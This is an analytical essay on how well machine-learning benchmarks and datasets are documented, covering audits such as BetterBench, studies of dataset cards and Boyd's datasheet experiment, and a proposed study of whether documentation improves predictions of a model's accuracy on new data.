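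Other entries can only come after release, because they concern what other people do with the benchmark. They include how often developers have tuned models on the test, whether its questions have spread across the web, and which errors users have reported. Gebru and colleagues ask who maintains the dataset and whether there is an erratum, and McMillan-Major and Bender want a new version of the data statement for each new version of the data. Dating every entry would make these updates much easier to interpret. An overlap check from 2024 is no evidence about a model trained in 2026, and a reason the makers wrote down during collection deserves more trust than one they reconstructed after critics found the problem.

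## How much existing benchmarks document

Almost every paper that introduces a dataset describes how its makers collected the data, but very few describe the people who labelled it. Several audits since 2024 have measured such gaps using different rules for what counts as documented, so a benchmark can do well under one rule and badly under another.

### BetterBench's scores

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria drawn from published research and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. Sixteen of the benchmarks test general-purpose models, among them MMLU, GSM8k, HumanEval and BBQ. Most of the other eight are simulated environments for testing agents. The team favoured widely used benchmarks, so the sample does not represent benchmarks in general. At least two team members read each benchmark's paper,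 website and code, then agreed on the scores. They ignored anything that outsiders had published about a benchmark.

Each criterion earns 0 points if the makers do not mention the matter, 5 if they mention it without dealing with it, 10 if they deal with it partly and 15 if they deal with it fully. Three criteria bear most directly on generalisation:

| Criterion | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points |
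|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Names the sources, with little on methods | Describes sources and methods in detail | Also covers provenance, licences and consent |
| Annotation | Mentions that the data have labels | Describes the guidelines and tools | Also covers the annotators, quality control and agreement |
| Representativeness | Mentions that it matters | Describes the sampling and discusses it in general terms | Also measures how well the data cover the population, and discusses biases |

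ImageNet was not in the sample, but it would probably score 10 for annotation under these rules. It would lose only five points for the missing voting thresholds, which made it hard to rebuild.

In Reuel and colleagues' paper, benchmarks averaged 10.1 for documentation, just above the team's threshold of 10 for a reasonably good benchmark. The documentation stage has 19 criteria, and only four (collection, preprocessing, annotation and representativeness) deal specifically with how the makers produced the data. Others include a software licence, comments in the code and acceptance by a peer-reviewed venue. A benchmark with the full 15 marks on each of the other 15 criteria and none on those four would average 15 × 15 / 19 = 11.8. An average of 10.1 is therefore weak evidence that readers can find out how the makers built these benchmarks. The BetterBench website breaks each benchmark's score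 down by criterion.

The results for single criteria are easier to interpret. Benchmarks averaged 5.62 for reporting statistical uncertainty, and 14 of the 24 had neither repeated model runs nor any measure of uncertainty. Almost none had standardised metadata, although the audit took place before NeurIPS began to require it.

### What dataset papers mention

A much larger audit used a looser standard. In *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024) examined 4,041 data papers (articles written mainly to describe a dataset) published in the journals *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief* between 2015 and mid-2023. For comparison, they added 232 papers from the first three years (2021 to 2023) of the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track. Most of the journal papers describe scientific data such as gene sequences or climate records, and few of those datasets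 are benchmarks.

A program split each paper into passages, picked out those relevant to a topic such as limits on use, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answer questions from them. Another model then classified each answer by whether it contained the requested information. An item counted as documented if the paper mentioned it even briefly.

By that standard, 97.4% of the journal papers described how the makers collected the data, and 97.1% of those with annotated data described the annotation. Other items were much rarer:

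| Item | Journal papers | NeurIPS papers |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on generalisation | 8.14% | 65.08% |
| Tools used for annotation | 73.66% | 95.59% |
| How the makers checked the labels | 30.46% | 61.23% |
| Who annotated the data | 3.56% | 2.20% |
| Who collected the data | 3.91% | 2.59% |
| Plans for maintenance | 0.42% | 53.88% |

The share of the journals' papers that report label checks is uncertain. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues give it as 45.80% in one place and 30.46% in another, and they write in their discussion that about 41% of the papers with annotated data mention no method. The 30.46% figure fits best, because their separate figures for the two journals are 39% and 9.75%, and the combined share cannot be higher than 39%. If 30.46% is right, about 70% of these papers mention no check on the labels.

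The program was also least accurate on label checks, where it was right in 72% of cases when the researchers checked about 1% of the papers by hand. It often counted a check on the data collection as a check on the labels, and these errors would make the 30.46% too high.

### Did the NeurIPS rules cause the difference?

NeurIPS papers were eight times as likely as journal papers to mention limits on generalisation. The program's errors cannot explain so large a gap. In the hand check, it correctly classified whether a paper mentioned these limits 94.59% of the time. At that error rate, even if every error went in the same direction, the true share would be between about 3% and 14% for journal papers and between about 60% and 70% for NeurIPS papers.

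Giner-Miguelez and colleagues credit NeurIPS's advice to authors, which recommended following a documentation framework such as datasheets. They also have some evidence for this from the journals. The items that nearly every journal paper includes are the ones the journals explicitly request. *Scientific Data* also has a section for "usage notes", and 12.37% of its papers mentioned limits, compared with 0.68% in *Data in Brief*. Of those *Scientific Data* papers, 61% had relevant passages in that section.

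But other differences between the two groups of papers could produce the same gap. NeurIPS authors work in a field where generalisation is a central concern, and 93.53% of their papers reported testing a model on the data, compared with 8.81% in the journals. A chemist who publishes soil measurements may not expect anyone to train a model on them. Authors willing to document their data carefully may also be more likely to choose a track that encourages it.

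The periods being compared also differ. The share of journal papers that mentioned limits rose from 3.3% in 2016 to 12.35% in 2022, so comparing only recent years would give a somewhat smaller gap, but still about 50 points.

The frameworks that NeurIPS recommended also cover the people who collected and labelled the data, yet the table shows that NeurIPS papers described these people slightly less often than journal papers did. If following a framework were enough to produce this information, these figures should have been higher for NeurIPS papers too. Authors may find it easier to write a paragraph about limits than to collect details about annotators hired through a marketplace.

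A better test would compare papers from one venue before and after its rules changed. NeurIPS changed its requirements in 2026, so researchers could compare the limitations reported in its 2025 and 2026 papers, and do the same for a conference that kept its rules. They would have to judge how informative the reported limitations were as well as count them.

### A hundred papers read by experts

For *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025), experts read 100 accepted and rejected submissions to the NeurIPS track from 2022 to 2024. They used DataRubrics, a scheme with ten dimensions, including who annotated the data, what guidelines the annotators had and how the makers checked quality. Its labels are descriptive, so a dataset can be labelled as partly human-written and partly generated by a model. One expert classified each paper and cited the passages supporting each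 answer, and a second reviewed the result.

Accepted and rejected papers reported annotation guidelines at similar rates. Winata and colleagues take this as a sign that the conference's policy works even on papers it rejects. The rates would also be similar if reviewers gave little credit for guidelines. The sample is too small and too mixed in subject to decide between these explanations.

When Winata and colleagues rechecked 100 of the experts' classifications with the help of answers from GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, they found that 26% were wrong, although a second expert had already approved them. Many of the errors were basic, with experts classing annotations written by people as the work of a model. The recheck may have favoured GPT-4.1 mini's answers because the researchers could see them. But if specialists looking for this information often get it wrong, ordinary readers will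 probably miss it too, even when a paper's authors think they have supplied it.

Winata and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 mini on up to 100 papers per venue per year from large conferences in machine learning, language, vision and speech. CVPR, a computer vision conference with no documentation requirement, consistently had the lowest share of papers reporting guidelines and quality checks. This is consistent with documentation requirements increasing reporting, but vision researchers may also differ from language researchers in how they usually describe annotation.

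### What NeurIPS requires and checks

When NeurIPS opened its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021, it encouraged authors to use a documentation framework and required a public link to the data and a licence. By 2025 authors also had to submit a Croissant metadata file. In 2026 the organisers renamed the track "Evaluations and Datasets" and, as Vanschoren and colleagues announced, made a minimal set of Croissant's responsible-AI fields compulsory, including those for a dataset's limitations, possible biases and intended use.

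Authors can fill in the fields with an online editor and check the file with the conference's validator. The organisers say that submissions without the fields "will be flagged during review", which leaves the consequences to the reviewers. The organisers ask authors to put the information in the file where possible, but allow a link to a section of the paper instead. A program that collects limitations from thousands of files would then retrieve only the link.

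The validator does not judge content, so an author could write "results may not generalise to all settings" under limitations for any dataset, and the file would pass. A program could check some entries, because the organisers have the data as well as the description. It could count the items in each class and compare the totals with the stated ones, or search for duplicates between the training and test sets. Only a reviewer with access to the project's records could confirm whether the annotators were experts or what the makers discarded.

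The announcement gives no figures for how well authors complied with earlier rules. The nearest evidence comes from the first three years of the track, when documentation was voluntary. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues used a program to search the NeurIPS papers and any documentation attached to them. They found that 90.95% of the papers had an attachment, but only 65.08% mentioned limits on generalisation in either place, although these limits are among the things a reader would most want from documentation. At least 25.87% of the papers (90.95 − 65.08) therefore had an attachment but no limits that the program could find.

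### Filled in, true and useful

Giner-Miguelez and colleagues quote two dataset papers that both count as documenting their limits, but the limits they describe differ in how much they help a reader. One paper, on a climate dataset for North America, warns that data near the US borders with Mexico and Canada "are not suitable for trend analysis", because many of the weather stations had not operated for the whole period from 1950 to 2013. A reader planning to study rainfall trends along the border would know to look elsewhere. The other paper, on a map of human pressure on the environment, says that the map, like all such attempts, does not fully account for every pressure, which is true but would not change a reader's plans.

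An entry can also be specific but incomplete, as it was for five of the ten benchmarks that Li audited. Li could find this only by examining the data, which takes much longer than counting filled-in fields. This is probably why audits of 24 or 4,041 datasets measure what makers wrote, while audits that check whether it was correct cover ten benchmarks or, for RVL-CDIP, one.

For the same reason, percentages of documented items are best treated as upper limits on the share of useful records. If 65% of NeurIPS papers mention limitations, the share that describe them well enough to help a reader decide whether a score applies to new data must be lower. None of these audits measured how much lower.

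### Cost and incentives

Documenting a benchmark takes its makers time, as Gebru and colleagues conceded, but mostly benefits later users. A benchmark's popularity also seems to depend little on its documentation. MMLU had the lowest overall score of the 24 benchmarks in BetterBench, 5.5 out of 15, yet the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini all reported results on it when they introduced those models.

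Scoring documentation gives benchmark makers a reason to improve it, but perhaps not the parts that matter most. Reuel and colleagues weight every criterion equally and acknowledge that makers could raise their scores by doing the easy things first, such as naming a contact person. They accept this because any of these changes improves a benchmark. But a contact person does little to help a reader judge generalisation, unless that person can explain how the data was filtered. Stricter demands could also disadvantage poorly funded research groups, which Reuel and colleagues warn could find some criteria, such as involving domain experts, harder to meet.

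A conference has more influence over authors than a scoring scheme does, because authors want their papers accepted. But even a strong incentive does not guarantee accurate metadata. Authors have good reason to fill in the research funding entry in publishers' metadata, since funders often want proof of what they paid for. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues compared this entry with the acknowledgements in the same papers, and found that more papers named a funder in the text than in the metadata. A Croissant file could also leave out information that its paper contains, particularly if the authors fill it in on the day of the deadline.

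### Letting a program write the first draft

If the effort of writing is the main obstacle, a language model could draft the documentation from the paper and the dataset's web page, as the program behind the *Evaluation Cards* website does. Earlier tests of the method that Giner-Miguelez and colleagues used measured the accuracy of such drafts by comparing its answers with the source papers. The answers were right 88% of the time about a dataset's uses, 81% about annotation and 70% about collection. The method was better at the simpler task of detecting whether a paper contained the information at all.

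Those figures come from GPT-3.5, and newer models would probably do considerably better. But comparing a draft with its source paper only shows whether the draft matches what the makers wrote. If they wrote that experts labelled the data when students did most of the work, even a perfect drafting program would repeat the error and pass the check.

Even a better language model cannot recover what a benchmark's makers never published, such as SimpleQA's annotator identifiers. Programs that draft documentation are most useful to makers who have kept good records but have no time to write them up. If the makers kept no records, an honest draft would leave the fields blank, and filling them with a language model's plausible guesses would leave readers worse off.

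## Whether documentation changes how benchmarks are used

A datasheet improves someone's judgement of a benchmark score only if five things happen in turn:

1. The benchmark's makers write an accurate record.
2. Someone who is choosing a benchmark or interpreting a score reads it.
3. That reader works out what the record implies for the new data they care about.
4. The reader makes a different choice or claim from the one they would otherwise have made.
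5. The new choice or claim is closer to the truth than the old one.

If each of the five steps worked four times out of five, a datasheet would help only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The last step could fail if a long list of limitations made readers distrust a score that would have carried over to their data.

Most research concerns the first step. For example, *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that the documentation of 100 popular datasets covered how to use the data much better than how it was generated. The few studies of later steps mostly involve training data or models rather than benchmarks. As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have compared how accurately readers with and without a benchmark's documentation judged a model.

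### Writing for strangers

The way people fill in documentation can cause problems for its later readers. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) describes interviews with 14 practitioners at one large technology company. Each had answered the full list of datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with. The practitioners thought documentation was useful, but they concentrated on whether people had permission to use the dataset and gave much less thought to whether anyone should use it or what could go wrong. They found it hard to tell what someone new to the dataset would need to know. When they could not answer a question, they usually did not ask a colleague.

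The practitioners also wanted software to fill in as much of the documentation as possible, an idea that Gebru and colleagues had rejected. Heger and colleagues caution that they were not evaluating datasheets. They had given the practitioners all the questions in a single document, with no advice on when to answer each.

Prompts can change what people write about. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) introduces DocML, a tool for *model cards*, which are short documents that describe a model rather than a dataset. DocML shows the standard headings beside the author's code and warns about empty sections. The researchers assigned 16 people who had built models before to improve an incomplete model card, eight with the tool and eight without it. Three people with the tool added something about ethics, and nobody without it did. This is weak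 evidence, because a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in five.

The tool did not improve accuracy. Bhat and colleagues had planted three contradictions between the card and the code, so the eight participants in each group had 24 chances in total to correct one. The group with the tool corrected nine, and the group without it corrected ten.

The closest evidence for benchmarks comes from Sokol and colleagues, who used a language model to draft cards for 100 benchmarks and asked the benchmarks' authors to check them. Of the 25 who replied, ten said their card was correct or needed only minor clarification, so the other 15 cards presumably needed more. Authors corrected details that readers need to judge a score, such as dataset sizes, data sources and the description of the annotation.

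### Documentation and downloads

Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, analysed all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a non-empty dataset card, but those datasets accounted for 95.0% of all downloads. On average, a documented dataset therefore had about 42 times as many downloads as an undocumented one.

A dataset card is very unlikely to cause a difference in downloads that large. The causation may run the other way, because a dataset's makers have more reason to write a card once thousands of people are using it, and users may offer to help. A third factor can also produce both the card and the downloads. For example, a well-funded laboratory that publishes a useful dataset will probably both promote and document it. The average also depends heavily on 82 datasets that account for 80% of downloads. If all 82 have cards, the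 ratio among the remaining datasets is about seven.

Even if cards did attract users, they contain little to help them judge generalisation. Yang and colleagues found that in the cards of the 100 most downloaded datasets, about 70% of the text described the dataset and its file structure, while the section on social impact, biases and other limitations made up 2.1%. People may read these cards mainly to learn how to load the data.

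Adding a card and seeing what changes is a better way to learn what cards do. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, did this for 42 models on Hugging Face. Each was among the site's 5,000 most downloaded models and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked for the site, wrote new cards that averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 of them in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next. For comparison, they picked 92 similar models at random and left their cards unchanged.

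They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after each upload:

effect = (change for models with new cards) − (change for models without)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as growth in the site's traffic. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same proportion if nobody had written new cards.

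The two batches gave different results. In the second, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), and downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. In the first and larger batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for those without. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but it fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models were online over the same holiday. The results may differ simply because the batches were small, and Liang and colleagues call for larger, randomised studies.

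More downloads would not show that people used the models more wisely, because a download count includes people who want a model for jobs it does badly. Suppose 100 people a week download a model, and 20 of them want it for such a job. If an accurate card persuades ten of those 20 to look elsewhere, downloads fall by 10% even though people are using the model better. If an attractive card brings in 29 more people with unsuitable jobs, downloads rise by 29% while more people use the model for the wrong job.

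### Boyd's experiment with datasheets

The best evidence on reading documentation comes from Boyd's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*. Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers the same assignment and randomly chose 11 of them to also receive a datasheet. In the assignment, a chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. The engineers received 171 photographs, described as a sample of a larger training set, and had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use the data. They thought aloud as they worked, and Boyd recorded their screens.

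The photographs were deliberately unbalanced, with about 71% showing men and 89% showing people who appeared to be white. A model trained on them would probably make more mistakes on other groups, so someone who noticed the imbalance would be close to noticing a limit on the model's generalisation. According to the datasheet, which followed the format of Gebru and colleagues, the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly male and white, and the people in them had not necessarily agreed to their publication.

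Ten of the 11 engineers read at least part of the datasheet, although nobody told them to. Three complained about its length and closed it, but came back when they had questions about the data. This is encouraging for the second step, but people are more likely to open a document when a researcher is watching and has given them three things to look at than when they are working to a deadline.

| | With datasheet (11 people) | Without (12 people) |
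|---|---|---|
| Raised any ethical issue while working | 7 | 4 |
| Raised unrepresentative data while working | 5 | 4 |
| Raised any ethical issue by the end of the interview | 10 | 12 |
| Considered looking for a different dataset | 4 | 0 |

The main result, in the first row, favours the datasheet. A Fisher exact test on these counts gives p of about 0.22, which means that if datasheets made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in roughly one such experiment in five. If the true rates were the 64% and 33% that Boyd observed, a researcher would need about 39 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

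The second row matters more for generalisation, and the groups hardly differ there. (The dissertation's totals for this issue are slightly inconsistent, so the counts could be off by one or two.) Many of the extra concerns in the datasheet group were about other issues, such as privacy. The difference might have been larger at another time. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when engineers in both groups may have been unusually alert to racial bias.

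After the exercise, Boyd interviewed the engineers and eventually asked directly whether they had noticed any ethical or legal problems. By then all 12 engineers without a datasheet had named at least one. The only engineer who never named any had been given a datasheet but had not opened it. Asking a question may therefore work about as well as supplying a document, at least for problems that people already know about.

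The last row concerns the fourth step, a changed choice. Four engineers with datasheets considered replacing the photographs with another dataset, and no engineer without a datasheet did. The same test gives p of about 0.04, but Boyd classified many responses, and comparing enough of them will produce some differences by chance. One engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the project altogether, which is a bigger change than replacing the dataset.

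One case suggests what a datasheet can add to looking at the data. An engineer without one mentioned a well-known project on bias in face recognition before opening the photographs, but after opening them described them as "almost uniformly distributed". Knowing about the problem in general did not help this engineer see it in 171 pictures, and a datasheet line giving the share of men and women might have.

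Boyd did not ask anyone to estimate how accurate a model would be, for which people, or on which cameras, so the experiment cannot show whether the engineers with datasheets judged the data more accurately. The datasheet in the experiment also clearly described an obvious imbalance. The vague entries in many real datasheets would probably help less.

### What readers do with a benchmark's record

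Benchmark users like the idea of documentation. Sokol and colleagues interviewed ten of them, mostly doctoral students, and showed each a sample documentation card. A strong majority expected such cards to help them choose and understand benchmarks. But they were judging a card they had just seen, and the researchers did not test whether it improved their choices. Reuel and colleagues plan to test the usability of Evaluation Cards systematically later, and so far report similar praise from people who tried them, one of whom called the time saved "huge".

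The interviews are more useful as evidence of how people read documentation. One user described starting with the overview and the description of the data, and added, "That would be enough for me to decide". If many people stop there, they will miss warnings about filters or class balance further down the page. More than half of the ten users asked for comparisons with similar benchmarks or for example questions and answers, which often show a benchmark's limits faster than a paragraph does.

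In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment with 235 people, including AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public. Each wrote an email for or against a proposed AI system, using either a one-page card or a full report on the system's risks and benefits. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. Both versions described the system, so the experiment compared formats and did not test whether having the information helps. It is still good evidence that a short record can be more useful to readers than a complete one. Benchmark makers could put the four or five facts that most affect a score on the first page and leave the rest in separate files.

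A short record can leave out what a particular reader needs. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined XTREMESPEECH, a dataset covering four countries and four languages that has an exemplary data statement. Annotators of the Kenyan part agreed with one another barely more often than they would by chance (κ = 0.13). The data statement describes the collection as a whole, so even a careful reader who relied on it would have reached the wrong conclusion about the Kenyan part.

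### Whether better-informed readers predict better

The last step has been studied least. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*. They wrote descriptions of 2,290 published test results for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each description covered the task, the origin of the data, the scoring and the prompts, but left out the dataset's name and the result. They then asked language models to predict the score.

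In a small pilot, seven doctoral students each made 20 predictions from the same kind of description. Their average error was 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.7 for predicting the average score every time, so the descriptions seem to have helped only a little. The comparison is slightly unfair to the students, because that average comes from the scores they were trying to predict. OpenAI's GPT-5 did better, with an average error of 14.7 points on the earlier results and 14.8 on those from 2025.

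GPT-5 was also much better than chance at predicting which of two subsets of a benchmark would be harder. This fits the evidence that comparisons are more stable than percentages, although here the comparison is between tests for one model rather than between models on one test.

The descriptions influenced the predictions. In 50 cases Park and colleagues changed only the number of possible answers, from two up to 20, and the predicted score fell every time, by an average of 15.6 points. They did not check whether the real scores would have fallen by as much. Among the 100 worst predictions of accuracy, 13 involved adversarial or filtered questions, so knowing that a filter exists is apparently not always enough to predict its effect.

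Everyone in this study had a description, so it can't show the effect of having one. The descriptions also left out summary statistics, which a good datasheet would include. The students had to predict scores without a known score to start from, whereas a benchmark user has a score on one dataset and must decide how far it applies to another.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) draws on 19,000 examples of people who saw whether a model had answered one question correctly and then judged how it would do on another. Their judgements followed consistent patterns but were not always correct. When the stakes were high, a more capable model could do worse on the questions that people chose to give it. A reader may therefore understand a benchmark's record well and still misjudge the model, if it performs differently on tasks the reader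 considers similar.

### An experiment that would test the claim

The missing experiment is not hard to design. Researchers would choose perhaps 20 pairs of datasets, each made up of a benchmark on which a model has a published score and new data for the same task, such as X-rays from another hospital. They would measure the model's accuracy on the new data but keep the result secret. Each participant would see the benchmark score and a short description of the new data, then predict the model's accuracy on the new data and give a range they are 90% sure contains it.

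Random assignment would decide what else each participant sees:

- nothing more, as when someone reads a score in a company's announcement;
- the benchmark's datasheet;
- a document of the same length with only the licence, contact details and file formats, in case any official-looking document makes people more cautious;
- no document, but the question "How might the new data differ from the test?", since direct questions worked well in Boyd's interviews.

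The main result would be the average absolute difference between predicted and measured accuracy. Researchers should compare everyone who received a datasheet, including those who never opened it, with everyone who did not, because people who choose to read a long document are probably more careful to begin with.

A study of whether datasheets help people predict a model's accuracy on new data has to include some benchmarks where accuracy holds up. Suppose a model scores 95% on two benchmarks, and its accuracy on the new data is 75% for one and 94% for the other. A participant without a datasheet predicts 90% for both and is wrong by 15 and 4 points. A participant with a datasheet predicts 80% for both and is wrong by 5 and 14 points. The average error is 9.5 points for each participant. If the study had used only the first benchmark, the datasheet would have looked very useful, when all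 it did was make the participant more pessimistic.

Detecting an improvement of 3 points would take roughly 390 independent predictions per group, if errors vary about as much as they did in the students' predictions, with a standard deviation of around 15 points. Predictions by the same person are not fully independent, so if each person makes ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, each group needs about 75 people. Errors would probably vary less than assumed here, because participants start from a real score. However, 20 pairs of datasets are a small sample of all possible pairs, and recruiting more people does not make up for that.

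Extra groups could show which entries matter if, for example, some received datasheets without the class counts and others received datasheets without the filters. A cheap pilot could use language models as participants. Park and colleagues already have the descriptions and the measured scores, so someone could delete the passages on data collection, ask a model to predict again, and see how much the error grows. A result for GPT-5 would not settle the question for people, but it would still be relevant because many people now ask a language model to read documentation for them.

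### Testing again instead

Someone who doubts that a score applies to new data can also label some of that data and run the model on it, as many practitioners already do. *More than Marketing?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 people in academia, industry and policy. They found benchmarks useful for comparing models but needed further assessment before choosing a model, so they built internal tests or used other kinds of evaluation.

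Even a small test gives a useful estimate of a model's accuracy. If the true accuracy is 75%, the score on 100 random examples has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or 4.3 points, and will typically be wrong by about 3.5 points. The students who predicted accuracy from descriptions were typically wrong by 19.6 points, and GPT-5 by 14.7. By the same formula, at an accuracy of 75%, the students' predictions were about as accurate as testing the model on three examples, and GPT-5's were about as accurate as testing it on five or six. People who also have a benchmark score and a detailed datasheet should do better. If their predictions had a standard error of 10 points, they would be as accurate as a test on about 19 labelled examples, and at 5 points they would match a test on 75.

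On these figures, anyone who can collect 100 representative examples and label them correctly should do so before studying the datasheet closely. But several common situations make this difficult:

- The new data may not exist yet, as when a hospital is deciding whether to buy a system for a clinic it hasn't opened.
- The important cases may be rare. If 0.7% of tweets are hateful, a random sample of 400 would contain about three.
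- The labels may need specialists. Three people who each spend one minute on 400 examples need 20 hours between them, and a radiologist's time is expensive.
- A reader of a published score, such as a legislator or a journalist, may have neither the model nor the data.

A second test set also needs its own documentation. Researchers could explain most of the drop in accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test only because they had the annotators' votes. The first test set's documentation matters too. A new test set from the same tobacco archive as RVL-CDIP would repeat most of its problems, and researchers would have to know where RVL-CDIP came from to see that they should use another source.

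A benchmark's makers write a datasheet once, and everyone who quotes a score can use it. A second test measures generalisation to only one kind of data at one time, and whoever needs the result usually has to do the work. If the makers release a second test set from another source, as the auditors of RVL-CDIP recommend, they do that work for everyone, though users whose data differ from both sets will still have to judge for themselves whether the scores apply.

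The proposed experiment could compare datasheets with second test sets directly by adding a group of participants who receive no datasheet but see the model's results on 20 labelled examples of the new data. If that group predicted better than the datasheet readers, benchmark makers with time for only one of the two should probably collect a second test set and write down how they did it.
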